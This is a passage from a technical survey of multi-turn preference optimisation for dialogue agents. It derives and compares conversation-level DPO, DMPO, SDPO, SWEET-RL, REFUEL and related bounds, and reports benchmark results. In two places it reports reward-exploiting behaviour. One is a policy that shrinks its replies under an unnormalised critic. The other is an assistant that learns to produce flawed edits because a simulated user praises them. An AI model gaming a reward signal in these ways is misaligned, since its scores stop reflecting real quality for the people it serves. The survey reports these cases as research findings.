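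To implement conversation-level DPO, developers run the full conversation through both the policy and the reference model but leave the user's tokens out of the log-probability sums. Including them would also train the model to write the user's lines.

The shortcut looks harmless, but Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show that it finds the best policy only under a condition that dialogue rarely meets. They start from the penalised goal for all $H$ turns, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence at every turn, and work backwards from the last turn. Let $Q_h$ be the value of giving reply $y_h$, and $V_h$ the value of history $s_h$, both for the best policy and after paying the KL cost. (In the discussion of critics, the same letters stood for plain expected rewards.) Then $Q_H = R$, and

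$$Q_h(s_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{h+1}}\left[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\right] \quad \text{for } h<H$$

$$V_h(s_h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{Q_h(s_h,y)/\beta}\right], \qquad \pi^*(y_h \mid s_h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)\, e^{(Q_h - V_h)/\beta}$$

The last formula gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q_h - V_h$ at each turn. Adding this up over all turns and solving for the reward gives

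$$R = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + V_1(x_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\right]\Big)$$

The first sum is the one in the loss, and $V_1(x_1)$ cancels because both conversations start with the same request. The last sum measures how much better or worse the conversation's prospects were after each user message than expected after the model's reply. If the history and the reply fully determine the next message, every term of this sum is zero and the loss is exact. This is normally the case when the messages come from a Python interpreter running the model's code, but not when they come from a customer.

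### A customer who gives up

Suppose the reference model always asks the customer for the date. Half of all customers answer "14 March", and the model books correctly. The other half write that they'll take the train instead, and the model says a polite goodbye. Nothing it could write would change their minds, so there is nothing to improve. The booking conversation gets a reward of 1 and the goodbye conversation gets 0. The expected reward was 0.5 before the customer answered, so chance added 0.5 to one reward and subtracted 0.5 from the other, which accounts for the entire difference.

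Conversation-level DPO can only attribute this difference to the model's replies. The question about the date follows the same opening in both conversations, so its contribution to the loss cancels. The booking already has a probability close to 1, which can hardly increase, so the loss can fall only if the goodbye becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss reaches its minimum when the probability of the goodbye has fallen by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The lost probability goes to other replies to a user who has just declined. More pairs of the same kind don't remove this bias, whereas in a policy gradient this kind of luck only adds noise.

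Xiong and colleagues state that the loss is biased when a person or another language model writes the other side of the conversation. They show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of $V_{h+1}$, so a predictable user introduces little bias. They propose training a second network to estimate the luck term and subtracting the estimate inside the loss, but leave this for future work. Adding this network would bring back much of the complexity that DPO was meant to avoid.

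Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, likewise extend DPO to several steps only for deterministic environments. They also explain why it might need more data there. For linear rewards with $d_R$ parameters, log-linear policies with $d_P$ parameters and $n$ recorded pairs, learning a reward model first gives an error from limited data of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. For DPO, the corresponding error is $d_P/(\beta n)$, or about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ once $\beta$ balances it against the performance lost to the penalty. They expect the gap between $d_R$ and $d_P to be wider in tasks with several steps. That seems plausible for bookings, where one line can check the database but getting the right ticket into it takes a fairly complicated policy. The main comparison assumes perfect optimisation, so it excludes any problems the reinforcement learning stage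 may cause.

### Multi-turn iterative DPO where the derivation holds

Xiong and colleagues tested their loss on mathematics problems, not on dialogue. The model could write Python code and read the output for up to six rounds. In each of three training iterations, the latest model wrote 20 solutions per problem and an earlier version wrote 10 more. A program then paired a random solution that had the right final answer with a random one that didn't. Gemma-1.1 7B improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

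Without masking the interpreter's messages, iterative DPO scored 1.2 to 2.4 points lower, averaged over the two tests, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The choice of reference model mattered more. The Gemma-1.1 model averaged 67.6% when the reference was replaced with the newest policy after each iteration, compared with 64.0% when the reference stayed fixed. The full method is closer to online training than to offline DPO because the updated model generates new solutions at every iteration, although each round optimises over a fixed set of pairs.

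### DMPO: one normalising constant for all histories

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, get rid of the differing $Z(s)$ terms by changing what the penalty measures. The usual penalty compares the replies of two policies at each history. Their method, DMPO, instead penalises changes in the *state-action occupancy* $d^\pi(s,y)$, which is how often policy $\pi$ reaches history $s$ and then gives reply $y$, with each later turn discounted by a factor $\gamma$. An occupancy is a single probability distribution over all pairs of history and reply, so the ideal one needs only a single normalising constant:

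$$d^*(s,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(s,y)\, e^{r(s,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(s,y)$ is the reward for one turn. Solving for $r$ and adding up the discounted rewards over a conversation gives the term $\beta \log Z$ a weight of $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$. This weight depends on the number of turns, so $Z$ still doesn't cancel between conversations of different lengths. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's sum by its own weight, a step called *length normalisation*.

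The occupancy of a pair at turn $h$ contains the probabilities of all replies up to that turn. The user's probabilities cancel against those in $d^{\text{ref}}$, but an early reply counts again at each later turn. Collecting the terms gives the conversation-level loss with a weight on each turn's log-ratio:

$$\phi_h = \frac{\gamma^{h-1} - \gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five turns, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, so do all the weights after the first, and the loss approaches ordinary DPO on the first reply.

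None of this removes the effect of chance in the customer's replies. In the example, the formula for $d^*$ would require the customer to say "14 March" in more than half of conversations, which no assistant can bring about. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal occupancy may be unreachable, and call their loss a good approximation. When the customer gives up, the loss still lowers the probability of the goodbye, at roughly half the weight when $\gamma = 0.9$. Length normalisation also makes an assumption about raters. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is close to 1, a success in five turns counts twice as much as a success in ten, which may suit bookings better than tutoring.

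Shi and colleagues tested DMPO with two 7-billion-parameter models on online shopping and text games, which again are not dialogue. They paired expert runs with the model's own runs, including many noisy ones with repeated or meaningless actions. DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but the largest gain was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one household game the Llama-2 model scored 0.433 with DMPO and 0.474 with DPO. After they removed the noisy runs, DMPO scored 0.701 in the shopping task and 0.724 on familiar science tasks. ETO, an earlier method that applies the unweighted conversation-level loss, scored 0.698 and 0.685. The PPO scores they list, 0.642 and 0.594, come from the ETO paper. A smaller $\gamma$ worked better with the noisy runs and a larger one with the clean runs, as expected if most of the meaningless actions came late.

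### SDPO: comparing only the part that went wrong

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) say that DMPO's length normalisation lacks a proper justification. They also object that comparing whole conversations penalises blameless turns in the worse one, and that the better one may have scored higher only because the other speaker behaved differently. The second objection is the luck problem again, which they address mainly by choosing better pairs.

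The setting is SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete in conversation. The agent first holds conversations with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o. If it scores below 7 out of 10 on its goal in one of them, GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered to the goal and could have gone better. The agent restarts from the history just before that turn and produces five new endings. If the best of these beats the original, GPT-4o selects the segment that earned the higher score, and a program takes a segment of the same length from the original conversation. The loss is the conversation-level loss summed over these two segments only.

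Restarting from a shared history removes any luck from before the bad turn, and cutting the segments keeps earlier turns and closing pleasantries out of the loss. Luck after the restart remains, and keeping the best of five endings probably selects for a cooperative partner. The pairs also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. When three of the researchers each checked 40 pairs, they agreed with its choice of turn in 27.3 cases on average, found it debatable in 10.7 and wrong in 2.

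Ma and colleagues derive the SDPO loss from the same occupancy formula as DMPO. Segments of equal length contain the same number of copies of $\log Z$, so the constant cancels without normalisation. The derivation seems less rigorous than they claim, because strictly substituting the occupancies would give earlier turns in a segment more weight, as in DMPO, whereas SDPO weights all turns equally. The ideal occupancy can also be as unreachable as before.

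SOTOPIA does at least allow a comparison of these losses in actual dialogue. GPT-4o scored the conversations of agents built on Llama-3.1 8B, which had all begun by imitating GPT-4-turbo:

| Training after imitation | Goal score, talking with itself | Goal score, talking with GPT-4o | Average of goal and relationship scores, three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| Single-turn DPO | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
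| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |

*Results of Ma and colleagues on SOTOPIA. Goal scores run from 0 to 10.*

DMPO's weights made almost no difference compared with ETO, which used the same data. SDPO did best, and also came first with a Mistral model. It trained on different pairs from ETO and DMPO, though, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead came from the loss and how much from the data. Imitating SDPO's preferred conversations without the rejected ones left the goal score at 7.76 in self-play, so the contrast between the two seems important. GPT-4-turbo wrote better preferred conversations than the agent did, but training on them gave a self-play score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for training on the agent's own.

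Offline training has a reputation for stability, but in one ablation it collapsed when the rejected segment was longer than the preferred one (three turns against one, or five against three), and the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. With one rejected turn against three preferred ones, the model remained usable but scored 7.77 in self-play, slightly worse than before preference training. Ma and colleagues blame the part of $Z$ that does not cancel. A simpler explanation may be that when the rejected segment is longer, the loss lowers the probability of more text than it raises.

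### SWEET-RL: a critic that has seen the answer

SDPO relies on GPT-4o to find the turn that went wrong. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic to judge turns, and gives it information that the policy never sees. The paper also introduces ColBench, a benchmark in which an assistant has up to ten rounds to write a Python function or design a web page with a simulated colleague. The opening request leaves out details, so the assistant has to ask for them. The simulated colleague answers using a finished reference solution that the assistant can't see.

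The training data are recorded conversations: 15,000 about code and 6,000 about web pages. In the first stage, Zhou and colleagues pair conversations about the same task by their final rewards and train the critic on these pairs. The critic takes the history $s_h$, the reply $y_h$ and the hidden reference solution $c$, and for code its score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

$$A(s_h, y_h, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{critic}}(y_{h,k} \mid s_h, y_{h,<k}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h,k} \mid s_h, y_{h,<k}, c)}$$

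The scores of all turns in the better conversation should add up to more than those in the worse one. This is very close to conversation-level DPO, except that the resulting model judges replies and doesn't write them. In the second stage, the policy generates 16 candidate replies to a recorded history. The critic ranks them, and a program takes a random reply from the top half as preferred and one from the bottom half as rejected. Standard DPO then trains the policy, which doesn't receive $c$ as input.

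Both replies in a pair now follow the same history, so $Z(s)$ cancels exactly and no customer's answer comes between them. Chance in the original conversations can still distort the critic's training. But a critic given the date the customer wants, 14 March, can score a useful question about the date highly even in a conversation where the customer then gave up.

With Llama-3.1 8B, the assistant wrote functions that passed all ten hidden tests in 22.4% of cases before training, 28.2% after imitating successful conversations, 34.4% after conversation-level DPO and 40.4% after SWEET-RL. In web design, its pages were closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 42.8% of cases after conversation-level DPO and 48.2% after SWEET-RL. Llama-3.1 70B, trained on the smaller model's coding conversations, passed all the tests in 41.8% of cases after conversation-level DPO and 45.6% after SWEET-RL.

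Most of the advantage depended on the critic's design. When the critic couldn't see the reference solution, success in the coding task fell to 31.2%, below conversation-level DPO. Without the division by $L$, it fell to 3.6%, as the policy's replies became progressively shorter. With only 3,000 recorded conversations, conversation-level DPO performed better, because the critic also needs data. Developers also need a correct answer to show the critic, which is available for a booking system but usually not for a conversation about someone's career plans.

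### Weighting conversations by their rewards

Pairs discard information about how good a conversation was. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, avoid them altogether and imitate every recorded conversation in proportion to its reward. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that collected the data, the exact value of a new policy is the average of $uR$, where $u = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$. These ratios can become enormous, but $u \ge 1 + \log u$ always holds. For rewards that are never negative, this gives

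$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[R \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The user's probabilities go into the constant because they don't depend on $\theta$. Maximising the right-hand side is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each conversation, and it involves no $Z(s)$ and no luck term. A very flexible policy would multiply the old probability of each reply by its expected reward under $\pi_0$, then rescale. Suppose the old policy asks for the date 30% of the time and succeeds in 50% of those cases, and books at once 20% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those. The new policy would ask for the date 7.5 times as often as it books at once. The customer's luck adds noise to the estimates of these success rates, which more conversations would average out.

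The resulting update is cautious and rather crude. The bound is tight only while the new policy equals the old one. If training makes a conversation ten times as likely, the exact formula gives it a value of $10R$, while the bound gives about $3.3R$. If all rewards fell between 9 and 10, the policy would hardly change, because every reply would get nearly the same weight. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also tried standardising the rewards for each task, as GRPO does, but this makes some weights negative, so the bound no longer holds.

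They tested both versions with Llama-3.1 8B on six question sets, each with and without written reasoning. The standardised version had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve tests. On ARC, a set of science questions, it reached 79.9% with written reasoning, against 64.0% for a turn-level version of DPO and 69.9% for imitation of the best conversations. Without written reasoning, imitation was slightly ahead, at 79.7% against 77.8%. Part of the gap to DPO may come from format, because in the test with written reasoning the DPO model marked its reasoning as instructed in only 8.0% of cases, against 97.9% for the reward-weighted model. The user was a script that posed the problem, told the assistant to think harder and asked for a final answer, whatever the assistant had written. Despite the paper's title, these experiments therefore provide little evidence about asking for clarification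 or dealing with unpredictable users.

### REFUEL: two futures from the same history

Gao and colleagues handle the random user by collecting new conversations. One iteration of their algorithm, REFUEL, goes as follows:

1. The current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ talks with the user up to a randomly chosen turn, which produces a history $s$.
2. It writes two independent replies to this history, $y$ and $y'$.
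3. It continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores them $R$ and $R'$.
4. After many such pairs, an optimiser fits the new policy to the differences in reward.

Let $Q(s,y)$ again be the plain expected reward after reply $y$, without the KL cost. $R$ equals $Q(s,y)$ plus luck that averages zero, and the same goes for $R'$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - R' \mid s, y, y'\right] = Q(s,y) - Q(s,y')$$

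The difference between two whole-conversation scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between two single replies, so raters do not have to judge the replies themselves.

The rest resembles the derivation of DPO. Maximising $Q$ with a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives a new policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$. Both replies share the history, so its normalising term cancels, and REFUEL minimises

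$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right) - (R - R')\right)^2\right]$$

The squared error matters because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the target. Suppose again that a question about the date leads to success 50% of the time and an immediate booking succeeds 10% of the time. The difference $R - R'$ is 1 in 45% of pairs, 0 in 50% and −1 in 5%, so it averages 0.4, the true difference in value. If labels recorded only the winner, the question would be labelled the winner in 90% of untied pairs. That share would be about the same if the success rates were 5% and 0.6%, where the true difference is only 0.044.

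Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training data cover. After $N$ iterations, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt{N}} + H\sqrt{C_s C_y\, \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the regression against the true differences in value, measured on conversations from the current policy. $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ reaches any history more often than the training policies do, and $C_y$ is the same factor for single replies. The proof also assumes a suitable $\eta$ and a first policy that chooses replies uniformly at random, which no developer would use.

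Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. If the current policy never asks for the date, regression can't show that asking helps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. The constants can also be huge, because $C_s$ multiplies small differences over all earlier tokens, as the exact correction for outdated rollouts does, and $\epsilon$ then has to be tiny for the bound to be informative. The theorem is more useful for identifying the conditions for success than for predicting a score.

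REFUEL's regression only has to get the difference between two replies right, so the model doesn't need to learn how promising each history is, as a critic must. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL therefore requires a weaker condition on what the policy can represent than an existing analysis of natural policy gradient does. They also show that the second reply acts as a baseline for the first, which reduces variance, although a baseline from a single rollout is still noisy.

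REFUEL is an online method, although its log-ratios look like DPO's. Each iteration needs new conversations from the current policy. In the dialogue experiments, Llama-3.1 70B simulated the user, and REFUEL did better on average than the DPO variants. A developer who only has recorded conversations can't run REFUEL, because the recordings don't show how users would have answered replies the assistant never sent.

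## Theory: what is lost by training on recorded conversations

A recording also fixes what the assistant said earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a model that tutors mathematics and makes a small error in its first turn. Suppose a student asks for help with $3(x-2)=12$, and the model wrongly expands the left side to $3x-2$. The student replies that this gives 14/3, but the textbook's answer is 6. If the training conversations came from an expert tutor who rarely makes such slips, they contain hardly any examples of a student objecting to the tutor's algebra. The model has learned to continue from correct working, so it may defend the mistake or add another.

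*History mismatch*, also called covariate shift, is the difference between the conversation histories in a model's training data and those that arise when it is used. The size of this mismatch varies. Ordinary tutors make mistakes and correct them, so logs of their lessons include some histories that contain mistakes. If the model still writes much like the recorded tutor, the histories that arise in use will mostly resemble those in the logs.

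### Origins in imitation learning

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. They start from the earlier result that a learner with error probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert reaches can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts on its own for $T$ steps. If the car drifts off the expert's line, the program soon faces views of the road that aren't in the recordings, and it may err much more often there.

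Their remedy, DAgger, adds the expert's corrections of the learner's own runs to the training data in each round. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If an expert tutor could repair a mistake in one turn, $u$ would be about 1 and the bound would grow linearly with $T$. If a mistake spoils the rest of the lesson, $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is quadratic again, even with DAgger.

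### The bound for dialogue

Wang and colleagues carry this argument over to conversations. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the policy that wrote the assistant's side of the recordings, and let $d_h^{\pi}$ be the distribution of histories at turn $h$ when policy $\pi$ talks with the user. Define

$$\Delta_h = \left\|d_h^{\pi} - d_h^{\pi_{\text{data}}}\right\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon_h = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi_{\text{data}}}}\left\|\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid s)\right\|_1$$

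The norm adds up the absolute differences in probability, so it lies between 0 and 2. $\Delta_h$ is the history mismatch at turn $h$, and $\varepsilon_h$ is how far the model's replies deviate from the recorded policy's on recorded histories. The proof has three steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, the joint distributions of history and reply differ by at most $\Delta_h + \varepsilon_h$.
2. The same user responds in both cases, and applying the same random rule to two distributions can't move them further apart. Hence $\Delta_{h+1} \le \Delta_h + \varepsilon_h$. Both policies start from the same opening messages, so $\Delta_1 = 0$ and $\Delta_h$ is at most the sum of the earlier deviations.
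3. If the reward at each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the expected rewards at turn $h$ differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_h+\varepsilon_h)$.

Adding up the turns gives

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\varepsilon_h$$

The bound weights the deviation at each turn by the number of rewards it can affect, from $H$ at the first turn to 1 at the last. With $R_{\max}=1$ and a deviation of 0.02 at every turn, the bound is $0.02 \times H(H+1)/2$, which is 0.3 for 5 turns and 1.1 for 10.

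### How far the bound reaches

The quadratic growth depends on a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, step 3 applies once, and the bound becomes $R_{\max}\sum_h \varepsilon_h$. The figures fall to 0.1 at 5 turns and 0.2 at 10, so doubling the length only doubles them. Wang and colleagues use this kind of reward in their experiments, so their claim that errors compound quadratically doesn't describe the setting they tested. The linear bound also applies to booking tasks, which succeed or fail as a whole.

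With rewards at every turn, the loss can come close to the bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time from the previous item. If it errs 2% of the time when the previous item is correct, and one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it, the expected number of wrong items is 0.28 in a sequence of 5 and 0.98 in a sequence of 10. If mistakes didn't spread, it would be 0.1 and 0.2. Students sometimes point out an error, which can stop it from spreading.

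The theorem is also less informative about training on recordings than its use suggests. It applies to any two policies, however developers trained them, and it limits gains as well as losses. A model that teaches much better than the recorded tutor has to deviate from that tutor, so a large value on the right-hand side can accompany better teaching.

For language models the bound is usually too loose to predict anything, because it counts every change of wording as a deviation. If the recorded tutor always writes "multiply out the brackets" and the model always writes "expand the brackets", the deviation is 2, the maximum, even though the student learns the same thing. A deviation of 2 at each of ten turns gives a bound of 110, but if each turn's reward is between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-turn conversations can't differ by more than 20.

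Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the quadratic account from another direction. Instead of taking the deviation as given, they ask how small it becomes after training on $n$ recorded runs. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the learner minimises the log loss, which is the usual loss for fine-tuning language models. The learner's shortfall is then at most of order

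$$\frac{R_{\text{tot}}\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Length doesn't appear on its own. Roughly, the log loss controls the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and a departure can't cost more than $R_{\text{tot}}$. With a reward of up to 1 per turn, $R_{\text{tot}}=H$ and the shortfall grows linearly. They even prove that querying the expert online can't improve on this without further assumptions.

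Two conditions limit how far this result applies to chatbots. The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly, which a small model copying a person or a much larger model probably can't do. The expert must also be deterministic, but real tutors vary their replies. For experts who act at random, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when the total reward can reach $H$. Their results also don't cover DPO or static-history GRPO, which try to improve on the recorded policy rather than copy it.

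### Measured mismatch in software agents

Measurements of history mismatch come mainly from agents that repair software, where the model interacts with a computer instead of a person. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models trained to imitate it on ten tasks. They converted each history into a vector and measured the distance between the distributions of the imitators' vectors and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Different samples of Claude's own runs stayed close together throughout.

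Their training results suggest that the growing distance did harm, though it need not have. They created corrected runs by letting a 32-billion-parameter student begin a task and handing over to the expert at a random turn, then trained the student only on the expert's part. After training on 3,000 complete expert runs, the student solved 36.0% of a standard set of tasks. With 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrected ones, it solved 40.0%. When they also trained on the student's own turns in the corrected runs, the figure dropped to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% before this training. So the student's histories were useful as context for the expert's replies, but its own replies were not useful as training targets, even though they had kept only successful runs.

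*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a 4-billion-parameter student's choices differed from its teacher's in histories the student had reached. Under plain imitation, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 later in training. With a version of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The final success rate was 22.9% with imitation and 27.3% with DAgger. Both studies used a stronger model to supply the corrections, which a frontier developer may not have.

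### Simulated users bring their own mismatch

Developers can remove history mismatch within a single reply without any expert. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, points out that the rule for updating the history is known exactly, because the new history is the old text plus the new token. The model can therefore train on its own partial replies using only computation. In dialogue, the rule $T$ that produces the user's next message is unknown, so online training needs either people or a simulator.

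Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the same way. They keep the policy fixed and swap the user. Let $\delta_h$ be the expected distance between the real and simulated users' next messages,

$$\delta_h = \mathbb{E}\left\|T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s_h,y_h)-T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_h,y_h)\right\|_1$$

averaged over the histories and replies that arise when the policy talks with real users. Then

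$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\delta_h$$

With $\delta_h=0.1$, unit rewards and ten turns, the bound is 5.5 if every turn is rewarded and 1 if only the last turn is. It has the same weaknesses, since a simulator counts as badly wrong if it says "the 14th" where a customer would say "14 March".

Online training thus replaces one mismatch with another. The model trains on conversations in which it wrote the assistant's turns, but a program wrote the user's. In logs of real conversations, the user's messages are genuine but respond to a different assistant. Neither bound establishes which mismatch is smaller in a given case.

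The simulator's error can also grow during training, because $\delta_h$ depends on the histories that the policy reaches. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated author who praises a badly flawed edit that a real author would send back. At first such edits may be rare, so the simulator looks accurate. But because they earn praise, the assistant learns to produce more of them, which moves training towards the conversations where the simulator is least reliable. Their remedy is to fine-tune the simulator on recorded user messages. That should help, but the simulator then becomes an imitator trained on fixed histories, and it too will encounter assistant behaviour that was absent from its data.

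### What the data must cover

Offline training has a coverage problem even without earlier turns, because a set of recorded pairs leaves out most of the replies a model could give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this for single replies. They assume that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the recorded replies, and consider the condition

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

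*Global coverage* requires this for every policy $\pi$, so any possible reply must have had a probability of at least $1/C$ when the data were collected. *Local coverage* requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

They show that DPO can fail without global coverage even if it has learned the recorded preferences almost perfectly. Suppose a tutor can give a hint, show a worked example or tell the student to give up, and the reference model never tells the student to give up. Let $\beta=0.1$, and let the rewards implied by the DPO policy be too low by 0.01 for both recorded replies. The probabilities of the hint and the worked example are then each $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of their ideal values, and the remaining 9.5% goes to telling the student to give up. The DPO loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the two replies'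 log-ratios, and both have fallen by the same amount. But the policy now gives a reply that has zero probability under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model is infinite and its penalised objective is $-\infty$.

An online method computes the KL penalty on replies that it samples from the current policy. As soon as the tutor tells a student to give up, the penalty applies. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy for that reward model has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$, and local coverage is enough. With $e$ for the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the recorded distribution, Song and colleagues prove

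$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\left(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{e}\right), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\left(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{e}\right)$$

$C_{\text{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$. The online method here learns its reward model from the same recorded pairs, so it uses new replies but no new human judgements.

### Where the assumptions fail for language models

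A language model gives every reply some nonzero probability, so the example with a probability of exactly zero can't occur. Global coverage therefore always holds for some finite $C$, but $C$ is enormous. If each token of a 100-token reply has probability one half, $C$ must be at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A dataset of realistic size would almost certainly not contain such a reply.

$C_{\text{local}}$ may be little better. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20, and Song and colleagues note that a reply with probability $p$ under the new policy can be up to about $e^{20/p}$ times as likely as before. Even for $p=1$, that is nearly 500 million. They assume that the constant is reasonable. They also assume that the online method finds the best policy for its reward model, so the theorem doesn't account for noisy gradients or collapse. It explains how online training can succeed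 with less varied data, but it can't predict whether a given PPO run will beat a given DPO run.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the separation itself. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* proves that DPO and reinforcement learning from a learned reward are equivalent if DPO may only choose policies of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled, for some permitted reward function $r$. This is compatible with the separation because ordinary DPO training doesn't enforce that restriction. In the tutor example, the restriction rules out the failure, since every such policy keeps the probability of "give up" at zero. Chen and colleagues also add a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping typical recorded replies probable, which penalises it for lowering the probability of both replies in a pair.

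Song and colleagues propose a different fix, HyPO, which needs no reward model. It keeps the DPO loss on recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled replies. They compared it with DPO on Llama-3 8B using MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. DPO lowered the first-turn score from 8.31 to 8.08 and the second-turn score from 7.89 to 7.41, while HyPO raised the first to 8.43 and lowered the second to 7.75. DPO's larger drop at the second turn is what we would expect from history mismatch, but one training run per method on a short test is weak evidence.

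In conversations, the data must also cover the histories, as REFUEL's guarantee requires. If a good policy is twice as likely as the recorded policy to make the right choice at each turn, it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to make the right choice at all ten turns of a conversation.

Online training can improve its own coverage, an effect that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies in iterative DPO. Once the first batch is large enough to move the policy towards the target, each new batch contains more informative replies than the last. To reach error $e$, this method needs on the order of $C\ln(1/e)$ pairs in total, while in the worst case any method limited to the initial policy's replies needs about $C/e^2$. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 takes $2.3C$ pairs online and $100C$ offline. The first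 batch still has to be of size $C$, so a policy that almost never gives the right reply starts slowly either way.

Their proof covers single replies, a simple class of policies and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also requires new judgements in every round. In the same setting, Kim and colleagues construct a scheme that mixes in replies chosen before training for how informative they would be. This scheme converges in two rounds without depending on $C$. A developer may therefore get some of the advantage of online data by choosing carefully which replies to have rated.

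## Controlled comparisons of online and offline training

Theory doesn't settle whether online or offline training works better in practice. A model should learn more from its own conversations than from recorded ones, but noisy gradients and an unrealistic simulator could outweigh this benefit. A fair experiment would start both models from the same checkpoint, put the same effort into each and test them with the same users. Dialogue researchers have only approximated this, mostly with simulated users, and the models they trained in the main studies had at most 8 billion parameters.

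### Five turns with a simulated user

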